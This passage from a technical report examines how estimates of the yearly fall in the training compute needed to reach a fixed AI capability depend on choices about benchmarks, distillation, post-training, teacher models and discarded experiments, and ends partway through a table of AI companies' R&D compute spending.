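Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method on their fitted scale a month earlier, but they put it in an appendix and called it quite unreliable. Their median factor of 10 came from ten bands, each 0.3 units wide and containing 6 to 12 models.

The width of the bands is one reason to agree. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, so a band spans about a year of progress. By the same estimate, a model at the top of a band needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom built with the same methods. A series that starts near the top and ends near the bottom can therefore show a sixfold saving even if methods haven't improved, and a series that runs the other way can hide a sixfold improvement.

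The main estimate starts from the formula capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where b rises as methods improve. To find k, Ho and colleagues used groups of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They had enough data for three groups, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models of each period, leaving out those known to be distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The annual factor is therefore

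e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimated annual factor depends heavily on k. At Llama 2's value of 0.20, ten times more compute adds 0.46 units of capability, while at Llama 3.1's value of 0.12 it adds only 0.28. If compute adds less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 family alone gives an annual factor of 4 (95% interval 1 to 10), and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20 (7 to 50). Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

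They also tried other choices:

| Method | Annual factor |
|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from three Llama families | 6 |
| The same, with distilled models and the Qwen2.5 family added | 5 |
| Models with the best methods for their date, k from three Llama families | 9 |
| Most capable models, k from all models together | 2.7 |
| A single regression on compute and date | 20 |
| Capability bands (median) | 10 |

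The 2.7 estimate is probably too low. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all models attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. The same two causes are hard to separate in the regression that gives 20. All these figures use the same capability scores and largely the same compute estimates, so they would share any error in those, though Ho and colleagues find the figures' rough agreement reassuring.

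Scher disputed the ranking of the methods. The main estimate takes its k from only twelve models, fewer than the band analysis uses, so the band analysis's lack of data seemed to Scher a poor reason to prefer the main estimate. Scher also argued against excluding distilled models from a measure of catch-up progress, because developers can use existing models to train new ones. Scher initially objected that Epoch AI's index often relied on just two test scores per model, but withdrew the point because it misread the data. Epoch AI requires at least four scores.

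### The exchange between Shah and Scher

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the capability-band study, challenged Scher's results soon after they appeared. Shah argued that they depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, Shah expected rates similar to those in earlier work. Catching up with such models might also be a different process from catching up with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, in which case a single number would not accurately describe either process.

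Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Llama 3.1-405B started only one series and was not the most influential model in it. Shah accepted that the claim had been wrong and noticed that EXAONE 4.0, with only 1.2 billion parameters, was also important in that series. Shah still thought the mean had fallen a lot for two data points, and so preferred the median.

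Scher acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 lacked a good compute estimate and was not in the data. It would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute. With o1 included, Grok 3 might not have been a record, and the line for a score of 45 would be less steep. Shah expected missing closed models usually to have the opposite effect and make measured progress too slow. Both can be right, because the direction of the effect depends on whether the missing model would have started or ended the series.

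They disagreed more about how to read the wide spread of results. Shah said the method is unreliable, however many models it uses, because its results range from almost no progress to progress by a factor of billions and change with choices that shouldn't matter. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence but pointed out that even the low results were mostly above the factor of 3 from earlier pretraining studies.

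Shah and Scher ended up close on that narrower point. Shah thought the factors of 16 to 26 at thresholds 30 to 40 were a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, description of how fast the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls. Shah also agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up progress, since it leaves out post-training and distillation, but thought Scher's figures overstate that progress because of what benchmark scores measure.

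### Training for the test

Developers can choose training data to suit the tests that buyers and journalists look at, and test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI warns about this for MATH Level 5, because many developers have fine-tuned their models on similar problems. If later models have trained on more of this material, a small new model can match a large old one on the index without matching it on other tasks, and the measured fall in compute-to-target overstates the real one.

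Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting recent tests into two groups: nine on which a leading developer had published its own results, and ten on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the tests that developers had reported, but random splits often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant.

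A difference of 0.12 units would still matter if it were real, because with k at 0.168 it is equivalent to a factor of about 2 in compute. If only the later models in a one-year series had this advantage, a true annual factor of 5 would look like 10. The test also averages over all models, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in particular ones. Small models built to score well for their size may be the most heavily tuned, and these models set compute records.

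The design of an index can also favour newer models without any tuning. Scher notes that hardly anyone trained models to use tools as agents two years before the study, and that no developer could prepare for tests that did not yet exist. Including such tests inflates the measured fall in the compute needed to match the older models' abilities, although the index may fairly measure the abilities that people wanted in 2025.

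Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on questions it keeps private. In version 4.2 of the index, from September 2026, private material carried 40% of the weight, twice as much as before. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, guesses that tuning should make readers only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry over some gains to other tasks.

### Compute spent on answering

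Training compute used to be a reasonable proxy for the resources needed to reach a given capability. Reasoning models weakened that link because they often score higher when they reason for longer, so a developer can raise a model's score by using more compute when it answers instead of during training. Compute-to-target doesn't include any of the compute used for answering.

Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, which favours newer models because the early records were set when models answered almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. If a one-time gain of that size falls inside the series for scores of 15 and 20, which each last two years and four months, it multiplies their annual factors by about 2.7.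 Removing it would lower those factors from 11 and 9 to about 4 and 3, close to the older estimates for pretraining. This correction is rough, because the gain on a ten-test average may be smaller than on two tests that reward long reasoning.

Whether to correct for reasoning depends on the question being asked. Scher compared reasoning to the transformer, whose contribution nobody would subtract from a measure of progress. Shah replied that the measure is meant to track the resources needed to obtain some benefit, and that training compute no longer captures them when producing answers takes a lot of compute.

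Scher answered that the cost of running a model matters little for dangerous uses. In one study of cyberattacks, a successful exploit cost about $24 in model use, which many criminals could afford. Shah thought this might be true of a model capable of causing a catastrophe, but that current models were far enough from that point that ordinary economic tasks, where running cost does matter, were the better guide.

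A model can write more tokens and still use less computation. To complete the Artificial Analysis tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. But it uses 3.3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so at 2 FLOP per parameter the newer model used about 4 × 10^17 FLOP and the older one 1.2 × 10^18. (These figures leave out attention, which adds more computation for long answers.) By Scher's estimate of market prices, running the tests still cost about eleven times as much with the newer model, $38 compared with $3.40.

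Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A target that fixed both the score and the compute allowed per answer would separate the two kinds of saving, but neither Scher nor Ho and colleagues had the data to set one.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

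Scher and Shah each forecast the smallest amount of training compute that any model would use to reach a score of 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
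| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 (4 to 63) |

Scher's central figure is about a quarter of the pretraining compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is enough to train a model with 3 billion active parameters on roughly 10.6 trillion tokens.

Because the index has changed, neither forecast can be scored as written. Version 4.0 replaced three of the ten tests in January 2026, and the top models' scores fell from 73 on the old version to about 50, according to the news site The Decoder. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. If the forecasts are taken literally, no model had reached 65 by then, although DeepSeek's model had done so on the old scale almost a year earlier.

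By the date of the forecasts, the index was at version 4.3, which kept only three of the original ten tests. Together they carried a quarter of the weight, and version 5.0 removed them in October. Raschka, who republishes the scores in an online gallery, warns that differences between versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Multiplying the old target of 65 by 50/73 gives about 45 on version 4.0, but this assumes that every model's score fell in the same proportion. The scores of small models tuned for the retired tests may well have fallen further.

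No other published result appears to settle the question. Someone could run the ten old tests on the small models of 2026 whose training compute is known. It would be easier to find DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's position on a fitted scale and look for later models that score at least as high. Artificial Analysis has begun to publish such a scale. Its *AI Trends* uses a separate Progress Index, fitted across its tests much like Epoch AI's index, to show change over time. But matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on that scale would not be quite what Scher and Shah predicted.

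Even a clean result might have provided little evidence about whether Scher or Shah was right. Shah's interval, 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, lies entirely inside Scher's, so any outcome within it would have fitted both forecasts. Scher had expected Shah to predict slower progress and remarked on how similar the forecasts were. Shah explained that the forecast accounted for the index probably exaggerating progress.

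### Estimates from 2026

Ho's new best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, is that the total training compute required, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Scher's corresponding guess is 20, well below the 60 in the title of the study, with an interval of 2 to 200. Both are judgements informed by much of the same evidence, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation.

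Ho also describes a comparison that doesn't require fitting a line to records. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One can estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match that score from how MMLU scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models. This suggests that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 per year, which is below Ho's central guess. The comparison is less sensitive to dates because it covers five years instead of a few months, but it depends on one test and one pair of models.

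A figure based on running costs is also lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms cut the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The estimate is based on the prices of models with downloadable weights, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Scher had treated similar evidence as a small reason to expect a figure below 20 to 60. The comparison is loose because running costs and training compute can move in opposite directions.

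*The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrict dangerous AI by limiting training compute, cites the whole range of estimates, from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall in the compute needed each year. Over three years, the lower rate gives a 27-fold fall and the upper rate a 216,000-fold fall. The upper rate is the weighted mean that drops to 25 when one threshold is excluded, so a range that ends at 60 gives too much weight to a few months in 2025.

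## Compute spent on teachers, pretraining and outside data

A model's published training compute usually leaves out some of the compute that made the model possible. The total for Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, omits the compute used to train the larger Qwen3 models it learned from. The same happens when a developer trains on text generated by another model, or starts from a network that someone else pretrained. The measured saving therefore depends on how much of this omitted compute the researcher counts.

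### Three boundary rules

The narrowest rule counts only the final training run. A full-lineage rule adds the compute for everything that run drew on, including training a teacher, pretraining a base network and generating synthetic data. A shared-lineage rule adds the same compute but divides it equally among all the models that rely on it. If the final run takes F operations, the rest of the lineage takes A, and n models share it, the three totals are F, F + A and F + A/n.

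Suppose the first model to reach a target took 10^25 FLOP. A year later, a student distilled from it reaches the same target with 10^23 FLOP, and 19 other students use the same teacher.

| Rule | Student's compute (FLOP) | Efficiency factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 10^23 | 100 | 1.8 months |
| Full lineage | 1.01 × 10^25 | 0.99 | No fall |
| Lineage shared by 20 students | 6 × 10^23 | 17 | 3.0 months |

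Under the full-lineage rule, this student could never set a record, however good the distillation method, because its total compute includes all of its teacher's. A student of a later teacher that used less compute could set one.

The shared rule is probably closest to how a developer thinks about cost, but it works badly for a historical series because n, the number of students, keeps changing. The first student's total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP on the day it comes out, 6 × 10^23 once there are 20 students, and 2 × 10^23 once there are 100. The lowest known compute would fall even if every new student were trained in the same way. It is also unclear how much of the teacher's training compute to divide among the students. If the teacher also serves millions of paying users, most of that compute could reasonably be attributed to serving them.

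### The cost of running the teacher

In the usual form of distillation for language models, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The teacher therefore has to process the student's training text too. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, include this in their formula for the total. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter and token, it becomes

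total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The terms are the student's training, the running of the teacher and the teacher's training. The second term divided by the first is N_T / (3 × N_S), so a teacher more than three times the student's size takes more compute to run than the student takes to train.

If the teacher in the example is 30 times as large as the student, running it takes 10^24 FLOP. The efficiency factor is then only 9, even without counting the teacher's training. Developers can save and reuse the teacher's outputs. If all 20 students learn from one saved set, the shared rule gives a factor of 15.

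Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rose with the student's size. When the budget also had to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always did better. So in this setting, distilling a single student saves compute only if the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. However, the experiments measured loss on web text, and distilling a skill such as reasoning after pretraining may work differently.

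### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

DistilBERT, a small language model from the company Hugging Face, is a common example of a large reduction in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, it has 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and used 3% of BERT's training compute. Ho repeats the compute figure in Epoch AI's newsletter as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction.

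The original paper, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019), supports the 97% but not the 3%. The student trained on eight V100 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that took 1,024 V100s for a day. That ratio is 2.9%, which is probably where the 3% comes from. BERT-base, the model whose scores the paper used for comparison, took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,536 chip-hours. The chips differ in speed, so the hours don't give an exact ratio. But a V100 would have to be about 16 times slower than one of those TPU chips for the ratio to be 3%, so the real saving in compute was probably far smaller than thirtyfold.

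DistilBERT also scored lower on GLUE than its teacher, BERT-base (77.0 compared with 79.5), so it has no compute-to-target at BERT-base's level. Setting the target at 77.0 instead would shrink the saving further, because BERT-base must have passed that score before the end of its run.

Sanh and colleagues also tested how much the student depended on its teacher. They had started it with every second layer of BERT, and starting from random values instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points. Removing the part of the training objective that matches the teacher's predictions lowered it by 2.96 points, while removing the ordinary task of guessing hidden words lowered it by only 0.31. The student thus depended heavily on the compute used to train BERT. They did not train a network of the same size from scratch with the same amount of compute, which would have shown how much compute distillation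 saved.

### Pretrained image networks

An image network can benefit from earlier compute in the same way. The largest versions of Google's Vision Transformer, from 2020, were pretrained on a private collection of about 300 million images before training on ImageNet. Suppose that after such pretraining, a network the size of EfficientNet-b0 needed only a quarter of an epoch on ImageNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, instead of four epochs. Counting only the ImageNet phase would raise the efficiency factor from 44 to about 700, even though the full run might have used more compute than training AlexNet did.

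OpenAI's tracker ruled this out for ImageNet by banning outside images. For translation, OpenAI didn't restrict training data but said it might later split those results into categories. The ImageNet rule limits data rather than compute, and it doesn't mention teachers trained only on ImageNet. The networks that Hernandez and Brown retrained all started from scratch, so their part of the series doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

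*Cramming* (2022) sets another contest, to train the best language model possible on a single GPU in one day, and bans any use of existing pretrained models. Time spent downloading and filtering raw text doesn't count toward the day, but time spent training a network to represent words does.

### Text that other models wrote

Microsoft trained its phi models largely on synthetic text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, for four days on eight A100 GPUs. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, training took about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The team used 6 billion tokens selected from the web and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

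OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5. If it resembled GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, generating the text took at least 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than training phi-1 did. Training GPT-3.5 would have taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as training phi-1. The compute used in phi-1's final training run is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to build phi-1 without GPT-3.5.

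Its successor, phi-1.5, relied on synthetic text even more. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), only 6 billion of its roughly 27 billion training tokens were not synthetic. Counts of operations leave out the human work that went into the new synthetic text. The developers chose 20,000 topics to seed it, and they stress that making a good dataset took repeated revision and an understanding of gaps in the model's knowledge as well as raw compute.

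Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. If so, leaving out the compute used to generate data usually changes the total by much less than leaving out the compute used to train the model that generated it.

### Three totals for Qwen3-30B-A3B

The earlier comparison of two Qwen models gave an efficiency factor of 11, since Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23. The largest Qwen3 model, one of the family's two teachers, uses 22 billion parameters per token. With the same 36 trillion tokens and the same 10% allowance for post-training, it took about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

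Adding all of that to the student's own compute lowers the factor from 11 to 1.4. The Qwen Team distilled six smaller models, and dividing the teacher's compute equally among them gives a factor of about 5. The full-lineage figure of 1.4 seems too low, because Qwen3-30B-A3B had its own pretraining run and used a teacher only afterwards. But its lead over Qwen2.5-72B came largely from post-training, so leaving out the teacher's compute overstates the factor.

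### Rules in databases and laws

Epoch AI's database, which most recent estimates rely on, includes the pretraining of any base network in a model's total and records fine-tuning compute separately. It does not include the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher. Two developers who build on the same model can therefore get very different totals. A developer who fine-tunes the 10^25-FLOP model from the example has all 10^25 FLOP included in the total, while one who trains a new network on that model's outputs reports 10^23 FLOP.

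If researchers include the base network's compute in each model's total, they count the same pretraining run more than once when they add up compute across models that share it. In a study of compute trends in China, Epoch AI left out separately fine-tuned versions of other models, such as Google's medical model Med-PaLM.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's compute total must include synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission also counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model.

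Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a compromise in which a developer counts the compute used for a teacher it trained itself and for any outputs it bought from others, but not for models or data that anyone can download for free. They exempt open resources because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them and because they are available to everyone anyway. To stop developers from releasing a half-finished model just to exempt it, regulators could still count the compute behind anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months.

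Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, because that figure leaves out DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model V3 learned from. The example is weakened by the fact that the released R1 was built on V3's base model, so V3's total already includes most of the compute behind R1 and omits only R1's own post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. A similar amount for R1 would raise V3's total by about 20%.

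### Should distilled models count?

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score fell sixfold a year. They excluded distilled models from this main estimate because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its final training run. When they included distilled models, the estimate was fivefold a year.

This is weak evidence that distillation matters little. The second estimate also added the Qwen2.5 family, so the comparison doesn't isolate distillation, and the difference between the estimates is within rounding error. With the inputs reported for the second estimate, a yearly gain of 0.3 units and a k of 0.1625, the formula gives 6.3 rather than 5. The method also follows the most capable models at each date, whereas distilled models are often smaller and weaker versions of them. Distillation could therefore have a large effect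 on the least compute needed to reach a given score but barely appear in this comparison.

Scher called the exclusion unprincipled, because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones and even to help with the research. Scher conceded that not every developer can use these models, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

Ho objects to using such savings in estimates of effective compute. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not let a developer with 10^25 FLOP reach higher ones. A better architecture might let that developer do so. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, so the teacher's performance is not a strict limit, but ordinary training always caught up with distillation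 given enough compute.

Both positions are sound because they concern different quantities. Scher measured catch-up progress, and a developer that is catching up can use an available teacher model just as it can use a published method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to compete: using richer laboratories' models, finding better methods, and copying other people's methods. But multiplying the largest training run by Scher's rate would be a mistake, because the developer of that run may have no stronger model to learn from.

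Distillation can also distort a trend as it becomes more common. Suppose it cuts the compute for the final training run fivefold and goes from rare to standard among record models within two years. It would then multiply measured progress by about 2.2 in each of those years and have no further effect afterwards, unless the technique or the teachers improve.

Researchers often can't tell which models to exclude. Ho and colleagues point out that laboratories often don't disclose distillation, and that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Most recent models have probably trained on some synthetic text, and there is no obvious threshold for calling a model distilled. Developers also generate text that they never use, so even they may struggle to say how much compute to count toward the final model.

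The most public dispute concerns R1. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* describes reports that Microsoft researchers noticed suspicious extraction of data through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, possibly linked to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, it would have done so from their answers, without access to their parameters. An estimate "without distilled models" therefore excludes only the known cases, and it may still attribute reductions in compute to new methods when they came from undisclosed teachers.

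### Post-training compute

Post-training counts as part of the model's own training under all three rules, but researchers often leave it out because they lack figures. Leaving it out used to matter little, since Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Even for o1, the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks was o1's base model. For R1-Zero, the figure was about 20%, and 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%.

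Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, those rates would make the two equal in about four to seven months. Such growth can't last long once post-training takes up much of a developer's budget. Scher judged in December 2025 that post-training compute was still less than a tenth of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models in the index study, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. The share is uncertain for 2026 models, and Ho wrote early that year that there was too little public data to work out a trend.

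The effect of the omission is easy to calculate. Let p be post-training compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. If R is the efficiency factor from pretraining alone, the corrected factor is

R × (1 + p_old) / (1 + p_new).

Leaving out post-training compute doesn't change the measured rate of decline if it is the same percentage of pretraining compute in the old and new models. Suppose instead that the old model had almost no post-training and that pretraining compute fell tenfold in a year. If the new model's post-training took 10% as much compute as its pretraining, total compute fell by a factor of 9.1. At 20% the factor is 8.3, and at 100% it is 5, which lengthens the halving time from 3.6 to 5.2 months. If pretraining compute fell tenfold each year for three years, post-training at 100% in the last model would lower the annual factor only from 10 to 7.9.

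For most models up to 2025, this omission is a much smaller problem than leaving out a teacher's compute. The problem could grow quickly if post-training becomes a large part of the total. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and may generate millions of answers to train them. Epoch AI notes that regulatory counts leave out this compute too.

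Using a teacher can also make post-training appear to need little compute. The Qwen Team reported that distilling its smaller models took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full post-training process it used for the largest ones. Post-training may therefore be a small share of a student's compute only because the most compute-intensive part was done when training its teacher.

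## Compute spent on tuning and discarded experiments

Before the run that produces a published model, a developer has usually trained many networks that nobody will use. The developer tries different learning rates, tests ideas on small models, compares designs and abandons runs that go wrong. The compute used for this work is development compute. Unlike a teacher model, which is useful in its own right, most of these networks are useful only for what the developer learns from them.

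Fixed-score studies do not count the compute spent on tuning and discarded experiments. Hernandez and Brown state that they measure the final training run of an already optimised model, and the language-model studies use compute figures for the same kind of run. Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had spent on training its released models also left out "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run.

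The boundary is less clear when a run fails partway. Suppose a run fails 60% of the way through, and the developers restart it from a checkpoint saved at 50%. The discarded 10% is development compute. An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves it out, but one based on total chip time includes it.

### Easier tuning and automated search

Hernandez and Brown name two opposing effects on the gap between the compute used in the final training run and the total. Some advances narrow the gap by making a network train well over a much wider range of settings, so developers need fewer trials. Batch normalisation is probably an example, since the original Inception network failed to train at a learning rate at which the normalised version trained well. Architecture search widens the gap, because developers discard nearly all the networks that the search trains. Hernandez and Brown thought measuring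 these effects would be very informative but did not attempt it.

In the following invented example, both new methods halve the compute for the final run:

| Method | Final run (units) | Trials | Total (units) | Efficiency factor, final run | Efficiency factor, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 20 trials of 10 units | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| New, easier to tune | 50 | 4 trials of 5 units | 70 | 2 | 4.3 |
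| New, found by search | 50 | 1,000 trials of 5 units | 5,050 | 2 | 0.06 |

A developer starting from scratch would much prefer the method that is easier to tune, but one who can copy the finished recipe has no reason to prefer either.

### The search behind EfficientNet-b0

EfficientNet-b0, which set the last ImageNet record with a 44-fold saving in compute, came from an automated search. *Accel-NASBench* (2024) lists it among the designs in the search space of MnasNet, an earlier network for phones, so the compute used in MnasNet's search is a good guide to how much EfficientNet-b0's search used.

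According to *MnasNet* (2018), the search program tried about 8,000 designs. It trained each one on ImageNet for 5 epochs and measured its speed on a phone. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 epochs, so each of the 8,000 trials was longer than the entire run that Hernandez and Brown counted. The three MnasNet models in the paper need 0.31 to 0.40 billion multiply-adds per image, close to EfficientNet-b0's 0.39 billion. If the average candidate was as large as EfficientNet-b0, the search took about

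8,000 × 5/4 × 6.0 × 10^15 = 6.0 × 10^19 operations,

with a multiply-add counted as one operation, as in the ImageNet study. This is 10,000 times EfficientNet-b0's counted run and about 225 times AlexNet's.

Estimates based on chip time are harder to interpret. The search ran for 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPUv2 devices, or about 6,900 device-hours, while *Accel-NASBench* cites an estimate of over 91,000 GPU-hours for a search in this space. If both the GPU estimate and the operation count were right, each GPU would have averaged about 0.4 trillion operations a second (counting multiplications and additions separately), or 0.3% of a V100's peak speed. The GPU estimate therefore seems to be based on slow or mostly idle chips, and the operation count is probably a better guide.

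A design needs only one search, however many people train it afterwards. Dividing the search compute equally among n training runs gives each run a total of 6.0 × 10^15 + 6.0 × 10^19 / n operations.

| Runs to AlexNet's accuracy that share the search | Total per run (10^15 operations) | Efficiency factor compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 606 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 4.0 |
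| 10,000 | 12 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 40 |

Using EfficientNet-b0 instead of AlexNet saves as much compute as the search used after about 230 runs. Compared with ShuffleNet v2, the previous record model, this takes 12,500 runs. These figures leave out the compute used to develop AlexNet and ShuffleNet v2, so they are somewhat biased against EfficientNet-b0.

Few people would train a network 12,500 times just to match AlexNet, but the search had other uses. One of the MnasNet models was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 and needed about a tenth as many operations per image. If both networks trained for 90 epochs, each run would save about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, and 50 runs would save as much compute as the search used. The main purpose was to make networks run more efficiently on phones. The MnasNet model saves about 3.5 billion multiply-adds per image, so processing 17 billion images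 would offset the search even if nobody trained the network again.

Search methods have improved too. *MoGA* (2019) describes a search that trains one large shared network in 10.5 GPU-days and uses it to judge candidate designs. The same network works for every type of phone, so with 22 or more types the whole search takes less than 2 GPU-days per type. That works out to roughly 12 GPU-days for a single type, compared with 288 device-days for MnasNet's search. This is a 24-fold reduction, but the figure is only a rough guide because the chips differ. A series that counts only final runs would not show the reduction, whatever its true size.

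Erdil and Besiroglu exclude networks found by architecture search from their data because they expect them to scale differently from others, not because of the compute used in the search. In the ImageNet series, the halving time stays at about 16 months without EfficientNet-b0, the last record, so its uncounted search compute matters a great deal for that record but very little for the measured rate.

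### When one method gets more tuning than another

Development compute also affects comparisons between methods. Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it carefully but may run the old one at its default settings. Some of the measured gain then comes from the tuning.

Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that the compute each needs varies between settings with a standard deviation of one halving. The best of 100 randomly chosen settings will need about 2.5 halvings less compute than a typical setting, so a researcher who tries 100 settings for the new method and one typical setting for the old one will measure a false gain of about 5.7-fold. Default settings are usually better than a random choice. If the old method's defaults are as good as the best of ten random settings, the false gain is about twofold, which is still larger than many real improvements.

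Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. In 2025, Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers, tuning each thoroughly, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times faster on the largest. Tuning just the learning rate of a commonly used AdamW baseline could make it up to twice as fast, which is as large as the biggest gains claimed for new optimisers. Fairer tuning does not explain the whole difference from the earlier claims, because the advantage of the best optimisers also declined with model size.

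A mistake in tuning an old method can have an even larger effect. For example, dropout put one of Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs at a roughly eightfold disadvantage.

AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, deals with the problem by fixing the tuning budget. In one track, every entrant gets the same number of tuning trials. In the other, the algorithm tunes itself, and the time this takes counts towards its result. The self-tuning score includes some development compute, but not the compute that entrants used to invent and test their algorithms.

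Hernandez and Brown think their ImageNet study understates progress, because developers had tuned only AlexNet for the target accuracy. More tuning of the later networks could only increase the factor of 44.

This argument holds only if AlexNet keeps its 2012 settings. The later networks were trained with a smoother learning rate schedule, and nobody knows how much sooner AlexNet would have reached 79.1% with one. Keeping the old settings is reasonable if the aim is to measure everything people learned after 2012, including how to choose a schedule, but it is less suitable for comparing the architectures alone.

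Tuning can also reduce the lowest known compute, but the reduction can be credited to the wrong cause. If a developer finds better settings for an old network and reaches the target with half the compute, the minimum has halved, even if someone wrongly attributes the saving to a new architecture.

### Experiments and final runs at AI companies

The best recent figures on development compute come from company accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

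| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total divided by final runs, in dollars | The same in FLOP, if experiments use chips half as efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to Sept 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
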